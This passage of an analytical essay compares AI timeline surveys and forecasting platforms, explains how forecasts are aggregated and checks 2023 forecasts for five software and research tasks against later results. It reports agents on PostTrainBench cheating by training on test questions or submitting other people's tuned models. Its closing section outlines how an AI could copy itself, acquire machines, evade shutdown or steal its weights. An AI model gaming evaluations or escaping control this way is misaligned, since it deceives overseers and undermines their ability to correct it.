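The XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, involved a much smaller group and required far more work from each person. Its 169 participants spent months forecasting in four stages: alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. Rewards for persuasive reasons gave participants a motive to share what they knew. A superforecaster who had never heard of a benchmark could learn about it from someone who had worked on it.

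Team members influence one another when they discuss their forecasts, so 169 forecasts are no longer 169 separate opinions. They can also be persuaded by arguments that are wrong. Months of argument didn't bring the groups to agreement on the largest question, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues cite the tournament's median forecasts as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

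The institute recruited 339 experts for LEAP, along with superforecasters and a sample of the public, and surveys them in repeated waves. The mix of experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* suits questions about whether businesses will adopt a technology, but an economist has no special insight into whether a model will find a security flaw. LEAP's members also write down their reasons. ESPAI's forecasts for the payment website are mostly numbers without explanations, so readers can't tell how many respondents pictured a shop using Stripe rather than a new bank.

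AI Digest made every question in its survey about 2025 optional, so the group of forecasters may differ from one benchmark to the next. The survey was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so early and late respondents had different information, but the organisers could see how much the announcement moved the forecasts.

On open platforms such as Metaculus, people choose which questions to forecast. This can work well, since someone who knows a particular benchmark well will tend to forecast that one and skip others. It works badly when few people take part, and some questions about AI have had only three forecasters. The median of three forecasts is the middle person's opinion, but the platform displays it in the same way as the median of a thousand, so it helps to check the number of forecasters before looking at the probability.

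### Whose judgement to trust

The argument for asking researchers is that they run the models and can tell a solid result from a fragile one. Grace and colleagues claim only that this makes researchers "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses", and they accept that their own respondents' answers vary too widely for most to be close to the truth. In their survey, 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the arrival of human-level AI. This is evidence against a sample of enthusiasts, but it also means that most respondents were forecasting something they had not considered at length.

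Superforecasters have shown their skill mainly on questions about politics and economics, which often resemble many earlier questions. They can consult a long record of how often sitting governments lose elections, but have much less to consult when asked how soon a new kind of software will be able to patch its own security flaws. According to Todd, superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did.

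Sarma and colleagues raise a different worry about researchers, that surveys of the field may overrepresent people who are optimistic about its potential. Part of this selection happens before anyone is invited, because people who think AI has little potential tend to choose another career. A $50 reward can't bring them into the sample. This selection would make researchers' forecasts too early, while unfamiliarity with the latest systems would make outsiders' forecasts too late. A disagreement between the two groups could therefore come from either error.

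Grace and colleagues' main reply to doubts about individual respondents is that averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings. Whether that helps here depends on the kind of error. If *b* is the error that respondents share, *s* the spread of their individual errors and *n* their number, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

when the individual errors are independent. Suppose that guesses about a date scatter with a standard deviation of ten years. Averaging 250 of them reduces the random part of the error to 10/√250 years, or about eight months. But if the guesses centre on a date five years too late, the average will be about five years too late, whether there are 250 respondents or 25,000.

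The question forms show that shared errors can be large. They gave 50% dates 17 and 34 years away, so at least one of those dates is 8.5 years or more from the best summary of what researchers know. Grace and colleagues similarly conclude from such effects that even the aggregate answer to a particular question may be a poor guide, and they recommend combining surveys with other evidence, such as trends and prediction markets. An error that shifts every milestone by the same number of years doesn't change their order. ESPAI is therefore better evidence that a payment website will come before a robot electrician than that either will come in a particular year.

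## How many answers become one probability

About 250 people gave usable answers about the payment website, each consisting of three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues could not simply average these pairs, because half of the respondents chose the probabilities and the other half chose the years. They instead fit a curve to each person's three pairs, averaged the curves at every year, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

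### Fitting a curve to three answers

The curves come from the gamma family, a common choice for waiting times. If *t* is the number of years since the survey, a gamma curve gives the probability that AI has reached the milestone by then as

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}} \int_0^t x^{k-1} e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here *k* and *θ* are positive numbers that differ from person to person, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. The scale, *θ*, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles the time until the person's 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The shape, *k*, sets the relative spacing of those dates. The 90% date is about 22 times as far away as the 10% date when *k* is 1, but about seven times as far when *k* is 2. A high *k* therefore describes someone who is fairly sure of the date.

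Every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and eventually approaches 1, so it poorly describes the views of a respondent who thinks AI can already do the task or who sees a real chance that it never will.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two of a person's answers exactly, but usually not all three. Suppose a respondent gives the website a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 6 and 90% within 20. These three gamma curves all reach 50% at six years:

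| | 2 years | 6 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Curve with *k* = 1 | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| Curve with *k* = 1.5 | 15% | 50% | 95% |
| Curve with *k* = 2 | 11% | 50% | 98% |

No other gamma curve matches all three answers either, so the analysts need a rule for choosing the least bad one. Grace and colleagues minimised the total squared error,

$$\sum_i (p_i - \hat{p}_i)^2$$

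where *p* is the respondent's probability and *p̂* is the curve's. Adamczewski objects that this rule treats a move from 90% to 98% like a move from 50% to 58%, although the former cuts the chance of failure from one in ten to one in fifty. He recommends minimising the log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily:

$$-\sum_i \left[p_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-\hat{p}_i)\right]$$

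The choice between squared error and log loss can change which curve fits best. Of the curves with shapes 1 and 2 above, shape 2 has the smaller squared error and shape 1 has the smaller log loss. In one real case, a respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski's plots suggest that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, though most of its curves are close to the log-loss ones.

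### Averaging the curves

Once each of the *n* respondents has a curve, the aggregate forecast for any year is the plain average of their probabilities for that year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

A small example shows how this differs from averaging dates. When *k* is 1, the gamma formula simplifies to

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

where *m* is the number of years until the person's 50% date. The chance that AI has still not reached the milestone halves every *m* years. Take three people whose 50% dates are 2, 5 and 20 years away:

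| Years from now | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 27.0% |
| 5.1 | 82.9% | 50.7% | 16.2% | 49.9% |
| 9 | 95.6% | 71.3% | 26.8% | 64.6% |
| 35.5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 70.8% | 90.0% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 5.1 years and 90% after about 35.5. The plain average of the three dates is (2 + 5 + 20)/3, or 9 years, when the averaged curve is already at 65%. The third person's forecast has little effect on the early part of the curve but largely determines the late part. At 35.5 years, it accounts for nearly all of the remaining 10%.

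If the third person had answered "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years, the averaged curve would reach 50% after 6.6 years instead of 5.1, then level off near 67%, with no useful 90% date. The plain average of the dates would be 33 million years. In the real survey, Adamczewski reports a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 among people asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of full automation of all occupations. Averaging the curves avoids such results. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number used for "never" made no difference, since any enormous number keeps that person's curve close to zero for centuries.

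There is also a mathematical argument for averaging probabilities. If *p̄* is the average of the individual probabilities and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), then

$$(\bar{p} - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

The averaged forecast's Brier score therefore can't be worse than the individuals' average score, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. At five years, the three people in the example give 82%, 50% and 16%. If AI has reached the milestone by then, their scores average 0.33 and the averaged forecast scores 0.26.

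The average forecast can be less accurate than the best forecaster's. It also can't be more confident than the group's most confident member. If several people each have a different good reason to say 80%, someone who knew all of their reasons might say 95%, but the average stays at 80%.

### The missing answer about 2028

The 2023 fixed-years form had no questions about dates before 2033, so its respondents contribute to a "by 2028" figure only through the early part of the fitted curve.

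Someone might give the website a 70% chance within 10 years, 90% within 20 and 99% within 50. A gamma curve with *k* = 1 that passes through the first answer gives 91% and 99.8% for the other two, close to the person's answers, and 45% for 2028. Curves through the same point with *k* = 0.5 and *k* = 2 give 54% and 34% for 2028. All three curves stay within six percentage points of all three answers. Someone who expected a breakthrough in 2031 and put only 5% on 2028 could also have given the same answers.

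The problem is much smaller for the fixed-probabilities form. The respondent who named 2, 6 and 20 years gave answers on both sides of 2028, so the three curves in the earlier table differ little for that year, ranging from 41% to 44%.

Fixed-years respondents make up half of the sample. If they all answered 70%, 90% and 99%, choosing a *k* of 0.5 rather than 2 would raise the combined figure for 2028 by about ten percentage points, enough to move a milestone from below 50% to above it. The published 2028 figure for the website would be better evidence if the survey had also asked everyone about a five-year horizon.

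### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024, AI Impacts published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, which varied steps of the calculation to see how much each affected the result. He tried other standard families of curves, both fitting rules, and "flexible" curves of his own design that pass through all three answers exactly. The method for fitting the flexible curves is proprietary, but he published the resulting curves.

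The choice of curve barely affected the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, given how badly some of the gamma curves fit, but most fits were acceptable. He mainly analyzes forecasts for human-level AI and whole occupations, for which most of the important dates are well beyond the first ten years. His result is less reassuring for a milestone expected by 2028, because the probability at year five is still a guess even if the curve passes exactly through the answers for 10, 20 and 50 years.

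The method of combining people's answers mattered more. When Adamczewski took the median probability at each year instead of the mean, the curves for human-level AI and for each of the four occupations he examined started lower but later overtook the mean curves. The same happens in the three-person example, where the median curve is the middle person's. It reaches 10% slightly later than the mean curve but reaches 90% after 16.6 years instead of 35.5.

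Adamczewski also considered other ways to combine the forecasts, such as taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). This gives extreme forecasts more weight. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. But a single forecast of 0% can make the combined forecast 0%, and many ESPAI respondents had curves at or indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Adamczewski could have capped the extremes, but the result would then have depended heavily on where he put the cap.

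His largest change was to combine the questions about all tasks and all occupations, giving each equal weight:

| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper gives 2116 as the 50% date for the occupation question, while Adamczewski's table gives 2110.) His combined 50% date lies between the two previous ones, as expected from combining the questions, but his 80% date is earlier than both. Averaging the two groups' curves can only produce a date between theirs, so the switch to the median must account for most of this shift. The switch also helps to explain why his 20% date is so close to the later of the previous two.

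Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose it mainly for convenience, because the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as the median of the years. He has moderate confidence in combining the two questions. A date halfway between two answers that are sixty years apart may describe hardly anybody's opinion, but he points out that the earlier analyses had already combined the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot. He also worries that people quote the forecasts selectively. Of 20 works citing the survey, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts, and six of those gave only the one about tasks, which has the earlier date.

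He is most confident that the results should be presented with at least two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, rather than a single 50% date, along with the range that contains the middle half of respondents. That range is very wide. A quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. AI Impacts plans to use his code for later rounds of the survey.

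### Average curves and median answers

LEAP's published results are mostly medians. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when the panel expected AI to complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median 50% date was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. A median is easy to explain, and it needs no fitted curve if each person has named a 50% date. It also doesn't change if the most sceptical expert moves from 2060 to "never".

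The drawback of this stability is that the median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed or how sure each of them was. It would also be 2030 if nearly all of them had said 2029, 2030 or 2031, or if half had named dates from 2026 to 2030 and the other half dates spread from 2030 to 2060. Sarma and colleagues show more of the disagreement on another question the panel answered in 2025, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

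When a group is split into two camps, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way. If 130 of 250 people give a milestone a 5% chance by some year and the other 120 give it 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 48%. If ten people switch from the first camp to the second, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only to 52%. The mean reflects the size of the change better, but it is a probability that no one in the group believes. Adamczewski found a split like this on the occupation question, where many respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and many others near 100%.

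An average curve also doesn't show whether its uncertainty comes from forecasters being unsure or from forecasters disagreeing with each other. The average is 50% if a hundred people all say 50%, but also if fifty say 0% and fifty say 100%. A planner should treat these cases differently, because in the second case half the group must be badly wrong, and it might be possible to find out which half.

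The choice of method affects the survey's published numbers. Grace and colleagues' averaged curve gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2027. In Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put a 10% chance five years away, in 2028. The median respondent given fixed years gave a 10% chance within ten years, by 2033. The published date is earlier than both because a minority with high near-term probabilities pulls up the average. The effect is stronger for full automation of all occupations within 20 years, where respondents given fixed years had a mean of 12% and a median of 2%.

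### Narrow bands and wide disagreement

Grace and colleagues' graphs of forecasts for human-level AI show the averaged curve inside a thin 95% confidence band. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range containing 95% of the researchers' forecasts. Analysts can calculate such a band by bootstrapping. A computer draws many samples from the respondents, each the same size as the original and allowing repeats, and calculates the average of each. The middle 95% of these averages form the band.

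For a single year, the band is roughly

$$\bar{p} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the individual probabilities. In the group with 130 people at 5% and 120 at 95%, *s* is about 45 percentage points, and the band runs from about 43% to 54%. Nobody's answer lies inside it. With 25,000 people in the same proportions, the band would be only about one percentage point wide, and the two camps would be as far apart as ever.

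The band around the human-level forecast narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was due to the larger sample, not to respondents' forecasts converging. The number of respondents rose from 461 to 1,714, which would roughly halve the band's width even if the spread of opinion stayed the same. Adamczewski calculates that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph, so he shows only the middle half of the curves.

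Another graph by Grace and colleagues has a bar for each milestone, running from the year the averaged curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. These bars are much wider than a confidence band because they combine each respondent's uncertainty with the differences between respondents. They still don't show where individual respondents' answers fall.

Some of the spread in individual answers comes from the form of the question rather than from disagreement. When the survey asked about automating the job of retail salesperson, the median answer on the fixed-years form was an even chance by 2043. On the fixed-probabilities form, about 85% of respondents gave an earlier date for an even chance.

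## Building a payment website and fine-tuning a language model: forecasts and outcomes

Labs had commercial reasons to attempt all five software and research tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023. If nobody has demonstrated one of them, that is therefore better evidence that the task is hard than it would be for a robot electrician, which few labs have tried to build.

Grace and colleagues print few exact dates for these tasks, and their charts don't show 10% or 90% dates. The payment website and fine-tuning had at least an even chance by 2028. For the two research tasks, their January 2024 preprint gives waits of 12 and 19 years. The security flaw isn't among the six tasks that the preprint lists as taking more than ten years, so its 50% date falls by 2033. The order of the tasks in the journal version's chart, which appears to run from the earliest 50% date to the latest, adds some detail:

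| Task | 50% date | Place among the 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment website | 2028 or earlier | 14th |
| Fine-tuning | 2028 or earlier | 18th |
| Security flaw | 2033 or earlier | 33rd |
| Replicating a study | About 2035 | 35th |
| Writing a research paper | About 2042 | 37th |

Researchers apparently expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres before AI could find and patch a security flaw in a popular open-source project, which is an odd order. Even a trivial flaw would count, but many respondents were probably picturing something harder, such as finding a serious flaw that experts had missed for years.

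AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and reported in its headline that they expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought". The headline is about advanced AI in general and doesn't give a date for any of these five tasks. The 2023 answers are also a harder test of forecasting, because respondents gave them before most of the relevant demonstrations.

AI Impacts has no official process for deciding whether its tasks have been achieved, and differences in the wording of the five descriptions greatly affect any verdict. The fine-tuning task requires "an existing open source LLM" and the security task "a security flaw", which leaves the choice of model or project open, so one success is enough. In the other three, a person gives the AI a set of specifications, a published study or a research question. These descriptions could mean that the AI must succeed on one example or on nearly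 any example it gets.

### Fine-tuning a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents almost exactly this task. Each agent received a small open model not yet trained to follow instructions, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. The agent had to find its own training data, write the code and run the experiments.

The best agent's models averaged about 23% across the benchmarks, while the versions tuned by the original developers averaged 51%. The agents were still well behind professional teams at producing a good general-purpose model, but they did much better in some narrower cases. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned a version of Google's Gemma that scored 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version.

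The milestone requires only an improvement on one metric chosen beforehand, so an agent doesn't have to match Google's engineers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max came out in November 2025, so that is the latest reasonable date for meeting the milestone, nearly three years before the five-year forecast period ends.

The fine-tuning task was probably feasible earlier. A lab could have picked an easy model and an easy benchmark, then built a system around a standard training script that needed only small changes between runs. A leading lab could have done this by 2024 without much difficulty, and some respondents may have thought in 2023 that it was already feasible.

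Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had already tuned. Submitting someone else's model is clearly not fine-tuning. Training on the test questions is harder to rule out, because it does improve the chosen metric and the survey's description doesn't exclude it. Any sensible judge would still reject such a run, but the verdict doesn't depend on those runs.

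### Patching a security flaw

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws and wrote patches without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11.

Only real flaws count for the survey. Planted flaws are a fair test of skill, but they don't count because they aren't in the version of the project that users run.

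Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. DeepMind researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, which might disqualify the result on a strict reading of "no more input from humans". It makes more sense to ask whether a person helped find the flaw or write the patch. An open-source project's maintainers normally have to approve a change before it takes effect, so ruling out all human approval would make the milestone almost impossible to reach, whatever the AI could do.

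DARPA's teams had two years to build their systems, while the definition of "feasible" allows a lab only one. But the teams had far less money than the labs described in that definition, and by the end of the contest everyone knew that the approach worked. August 2025 is therefore a cautious date for this milestone. If the researchers' 50% date was close to 2033, their forecast was about eight years too late.

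Neither result shows that AI can make a project secure, because a system that patches 11 flaws may have missed a hundred others. A project's owner would care about the missed flaws, but the survey included no question about them.

### Building the payment website

Whether AI has met the website milestone is harder to judge. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, tests models on a task close to the survey's. A model must build a complete web application from a written specification, with user accounts, a database and, where specified, payments through a test version of Stripe. Another AI then tries to use the finished site in a browser as a customer would, for example by signing up or placing an order. By early 2026, about 60% of these attempts succeeded on sites built by the best models.

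That figure leaves open how many of the sites worked. There are about ten sequences per application. If failures were spread at random, the chance that a site passed all ten would be

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or less than 1%. If the failures were concentrated in a few applications, more than half of the sites could have been faultless. The truth is presumably somewhere between, since a broken login page spoils everything behind it, while a wrong total on an invoice may spoil only one sequence.

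A site can also work for customers and still be unsafe. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications for *BaxBench*, then attacked the programs. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working code in 62% of cases. On average, the team could exploit about half of each model's working programs.

Sites already in use had similar problems. In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the coding company Replit, scanned 1,645 sites built with Lovable, a competing product. In 170 of them, about one in ten, the database gave outsiders access to information that should have been private. The usual fault was a missing or badly written rule about who could read which records, which a shop owner testing the site as an ordinary customer would be unlikely to notice. The remaining sites may have had other faults.

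Those owners had usually guided the AI through many rounds of requests, so their sites don't meet the condition of no further human input, but they show that the AI had most of the skills needed. By the end of 2025, a top lab could have chosen an ordinary shop, generated dozens of versions of its site and run automatic tests of the checkout and its security. At least one version would very likely have been good enough. On that lenient reading, the researchers' forecast was two or three years too late.

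The forecast looks much better on a strict reading. If AI must turn almost any reasonable specification into a secure site at the first attempt, the models of early 2026 were not good enough. Later models are considerably stronger and may meet even this standard before 2028, but a score of 60% that doesn't account for security doesn't show that AI had already met it. Whether the researchers were clearly wrong or fairly accurate therefore depends on whether AI has to build one good site or produce them reliably.

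### Replicating a study

Two benchmarks test different versions of the replication task. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave agents the code and data behind published papers and asked them to run the code and report particular results. The best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95% of those tasks. By then the team had corrected faults in the automatic grading, which had been marking correct answers wrong.

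*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, made the task far harder. Agents had to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference, writing all the code themselves without seeing the original code. The original researchers helped divide the replications into 8,316 separately graded items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 21%. On a smaller set of papers, machine-learning researchers who had doctorates or were in doctoral programmes scored 41% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 27%.

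The survey specifies the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, whose participants write a report on whether a paper's main claims hold up. They must decide which claims matter and which experiments would test them, so they have to do more than run existing code. But they may use the original code and don't have to rebuild everything from scratch, so people who scored 41% on PaperBench might well have written an acceptable report.

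The milestone therefore lies between the two benchmarks. By the end of 2025, AI could almost always do the mechanical part when the code was available. A lab that chose a suitable paper could probably have had an agent add the extra experiments and write the report, which would put the milestone nine or ten years ahead of the 2035 forecast. This conclusion is less certain than the one for fine-tuning, because the challenge's own reviewers didn't judge an agent's report in either benchmark. If "a study" means any study from a leading conference, including those with no published code or with enormous computing costs, the evidence from 2025 is far from showing that AI had reached the milestone.

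### Writing a paper that a conference could accept

Peer reviewers can judge the research paper independently, though not very consistently. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the first widely reported case in *The AI Scientist-v2*. Their system, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote papers. With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

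The result came close to the milestone but did not reach it. Sakana put typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops and 20–30% for main conferences, and its own staff thought none of the three papers met the standard for the main ICLR programme. People also chose which papers to submit.

A few months later, the company Intology reported that the main conference of ACL, the leading association for research on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Intology said that people had helped only with figures, citation formatting and small corrections. The conference is highly selective and publishes a great deal of machine learning research, though ACL isn't one of the six venues from which AI Impacts recruited. Fixing a figure is human input on a literal reading, but it doesn't make a weak paper publishable.

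The number of attempts matters here too. Suppose reviewers would accept a certain kind of mediocre paper 5% of the time. If a company submits 20 of them, the chance of at least one acceptance is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

so one accepted paper is weak evidence unless the company also says how many others it submitted. The survey's wording is generous on this point, because it asks for a paper "of a quality that could be accepted", and a lucky paper was evidently one that could be.

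The ACL paper makes 2025 a defensible date for the milestone, about 17 years earlier than forecast. That would be by far the largest error of the five. But the date depends on the most generous reading, in which the AI needs to produce only one acceptable paper and the person testing it can choose a question that suits the AI. A single acceptance does not show that any AI in 2025 could take almost any sensible machine learning question and produce a publishable study.

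### How surprised the researchers should be

A forecast of 50% by 2042 doesn't rule out 2025. To see how unlikely the lenient dates were, take the simplest gamma curve, with a shape (*k*) of 1. Using the latest 50% date that fits the published results, it gives these rough figures:

| Task | Latest 50% date | Lenient date of success | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment website | 2028 | End of 2025 | 26% |
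| Fine-tuning | 2028 | November 2025 | 25% |
| Security flaw | 2033 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Replicating a study | 2035 | End of 2025 | 12% |
| Writing a research paper | 2042 | Mid-2025 | 6% |

The real averaged curves have other shapes, and the shape matters most in the early years. For the research paper, a gamma curve with a shape parameter of 0.5 gives 16% instead of 6%, and one with a shape parameter of 2 gives about 1%.

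None of the five results would be astonishing alone. If the tasks were independent, the chance that all five would be done this early would be about one in 18,000. But the same improvements in coding agents helped with all five, and if a single cause decided them all, the chance could be as high as 6%, which is the chance that the least likely task would be done this early. The lenient verdicts are therefore decent evidence that the curves predicted dates that were too late.

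### Demonstrations and dependable work

The best argument that AI passed these tasks early is that the survey asked about feasibility, so a lab can discard its failed attempts and count the successes. The many bad websites that AI produces don't refute that argument.

The best counterevidence comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's benchmark index. That gap is a good reason not to infer too much about working ability from *PaperBench* or *Vibe Code Bench*.

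Two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would, but on research tasks they tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings were important. These faults are serious in a researcher but would matter much less in building a payment website.

Epoch also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. This weakens the case for early success on tasks where a lab runs many attempts and must choose the best without a person's help. A lab can use software tests to choose among payment forms and benchmark scores to choose among fine-tuned models. Nothing comparable exists for research papers, so an AI that overrates its own work may keep the wrong one.

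The verdicts are therefore most certain for tasks whose answers a machine can check. By the end of 2025, AI had clearly passed the fine-tuning and security tasks, and had very probably passed the website task as the survey defined it. It had likely passed the replication task too, though this is less certain. Whether it had passed the research paper task depends on how much weight a judge gives to one acceptance.

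Epoch's test is more relevant to the survey's forecast for the whole occupation of AI researcher. Respondents treated that as much harder than writing a paper. In Grace and colleagues' chart, it comes after the job of surgeon and after solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents were also unusually unsure about it. Among those asked to give dates, the average predicted wait until a 50% chance of it happening fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023, even with the most extreme answers left out. Respondents also skipped this question about their own profession more often than any other.

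## Self-replication: forecasts and test results

None of ESPAI's 39 tasks is about self-replication. The closest is fine-tuning, in which an AI improves an existing model but doesn't copy itself. AI could fine-tune a model by November 2025 at the latest, but this is little evidence about whether it could set itself up on another computer.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested two ways for language models to reproduce. Some models trained a "child" model on their own output, and others copied their weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which make up most of its files) with random changes. Small models could reproduce and evolve in these ways, but Hintze judges that training a successor remains technically and economically infeasible for a large model. For now, a large model would have to replicate by copying existing files.

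### From copying files to spreading

| What the AI does | What people give it | What it must manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself to a machine it has been given | Its own files and access to a second machine | Moving the files and getting the copy to run |
| Gets a machine and runs there | Its own files | Buying, renting or breaking into a machine as well |
| Keeps spreading despite resistance | At most a first machine | Repeating this faster than people can stop it |

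*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself (including its weights, application code and the software it runs on) on other machines without human supervision. An AI could meet that definition by copying itself to a machine that researchers gave it. METR (2024) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a far more demanding set of abilities, which an AI would need to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new problems.

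Each ability in the table requires the one above it, so consistent forecasts for the same date must satisfy

$$P(\text{keeps spreading}) \leq P(\text{gets a machine}) \leq P(\text{copies itself})$$

A forecaster could reasonably have put these at 5%, 50% and 95% for the end of 2026. Reporting any one of those figures in a headline as "the chance of self-replication" would mislead most readers.

The difficulty of self-replication also depends on what the AI copies. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that text files of around 50 kilobytes define agents such as OpenClaw, a framework that helps a language model take long series of actions. Such an agent could copy those files and keep using a company's model over the internet. The weights of a mid-sized open model take up about 119 gigabytes, over two million times as much. Copying the text files is much easier, but the company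 can cut off every copy at once by closing the accounts they use.

Finally, a forecast can be about what AI is able to do, what it tends to do, or what somebody makes it do. A criminal who wants to release a self-copying AI only needs one that is able to copy itself. An AI that escapes its developer would also have to try to copy itself without being told to, and it would have to steal its own weights first if the developer keeps them private.

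### The forecasts

Three public questions cover parts of this range. Two are on Metaculus: *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023) and *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024). The third is a play-money market in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* series, on whether an AI system will self-replicate on the open internet like a computer virus before 2030.

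| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 found capable | 1.8% | 106 | December 2024, and again in November 2025 |
| First capable model | 5 November 2026 | 2 | February 2025 |
| First capable model | 13 May 2026 | 3 | October 2025 |
| Spread like a virus before 2030 | 82% | 18 | April 2025 |

The first question opened in March 2023, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and found it ineffective at replicating by itself. The 1.8% forecast applied to one model and one evaluator, not to AI in general. A "yes" required the evaluator to test the model and publish a positive finding by 1 January 2026.

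The question about the first capable model has no such restriction, but only two people had answered it by February 2025 and three by October. Over that period, its forecast date moved forward by almost six months. The change could reflect news about AI, the newcomer's opinion or a revised forecast from one of the original two. In February Metaculus also showed a middle range of December 2025 to October 2027, which looks like a measure of uncertainty but was based on only two people's forecasts.

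Manifold's market and a matching Metaculus question share much clearer rules. An AI system based on a language model or something similar must copy itself onto at least 50 devices without continuing human control. At least ten of the devices must have a different owner from the rest, and at least one copy must have made a further copy. The release can be deliberate or accidental. The rules don't require the AI to carry its own weights or to survive attempts to remove it, so a worm that infected 50 machines and vanished the next day could qualify.

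Deliberate release counts, so someone could accept the 82% and still think an AI is very unlikely to escape on its own. But the price is poor evidence. The market had drawn only about 2,400 units of play money, when the same page was offering visitors 1,000. Traders also had little to gain from correcting the price. One who was certain of "yes" could buy at 82 and collect 100 in January 2030, a return of about 4% a year in a currency that nobody can cash out. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but an average over its markets can't show that a market with 18 traders is that accurate.

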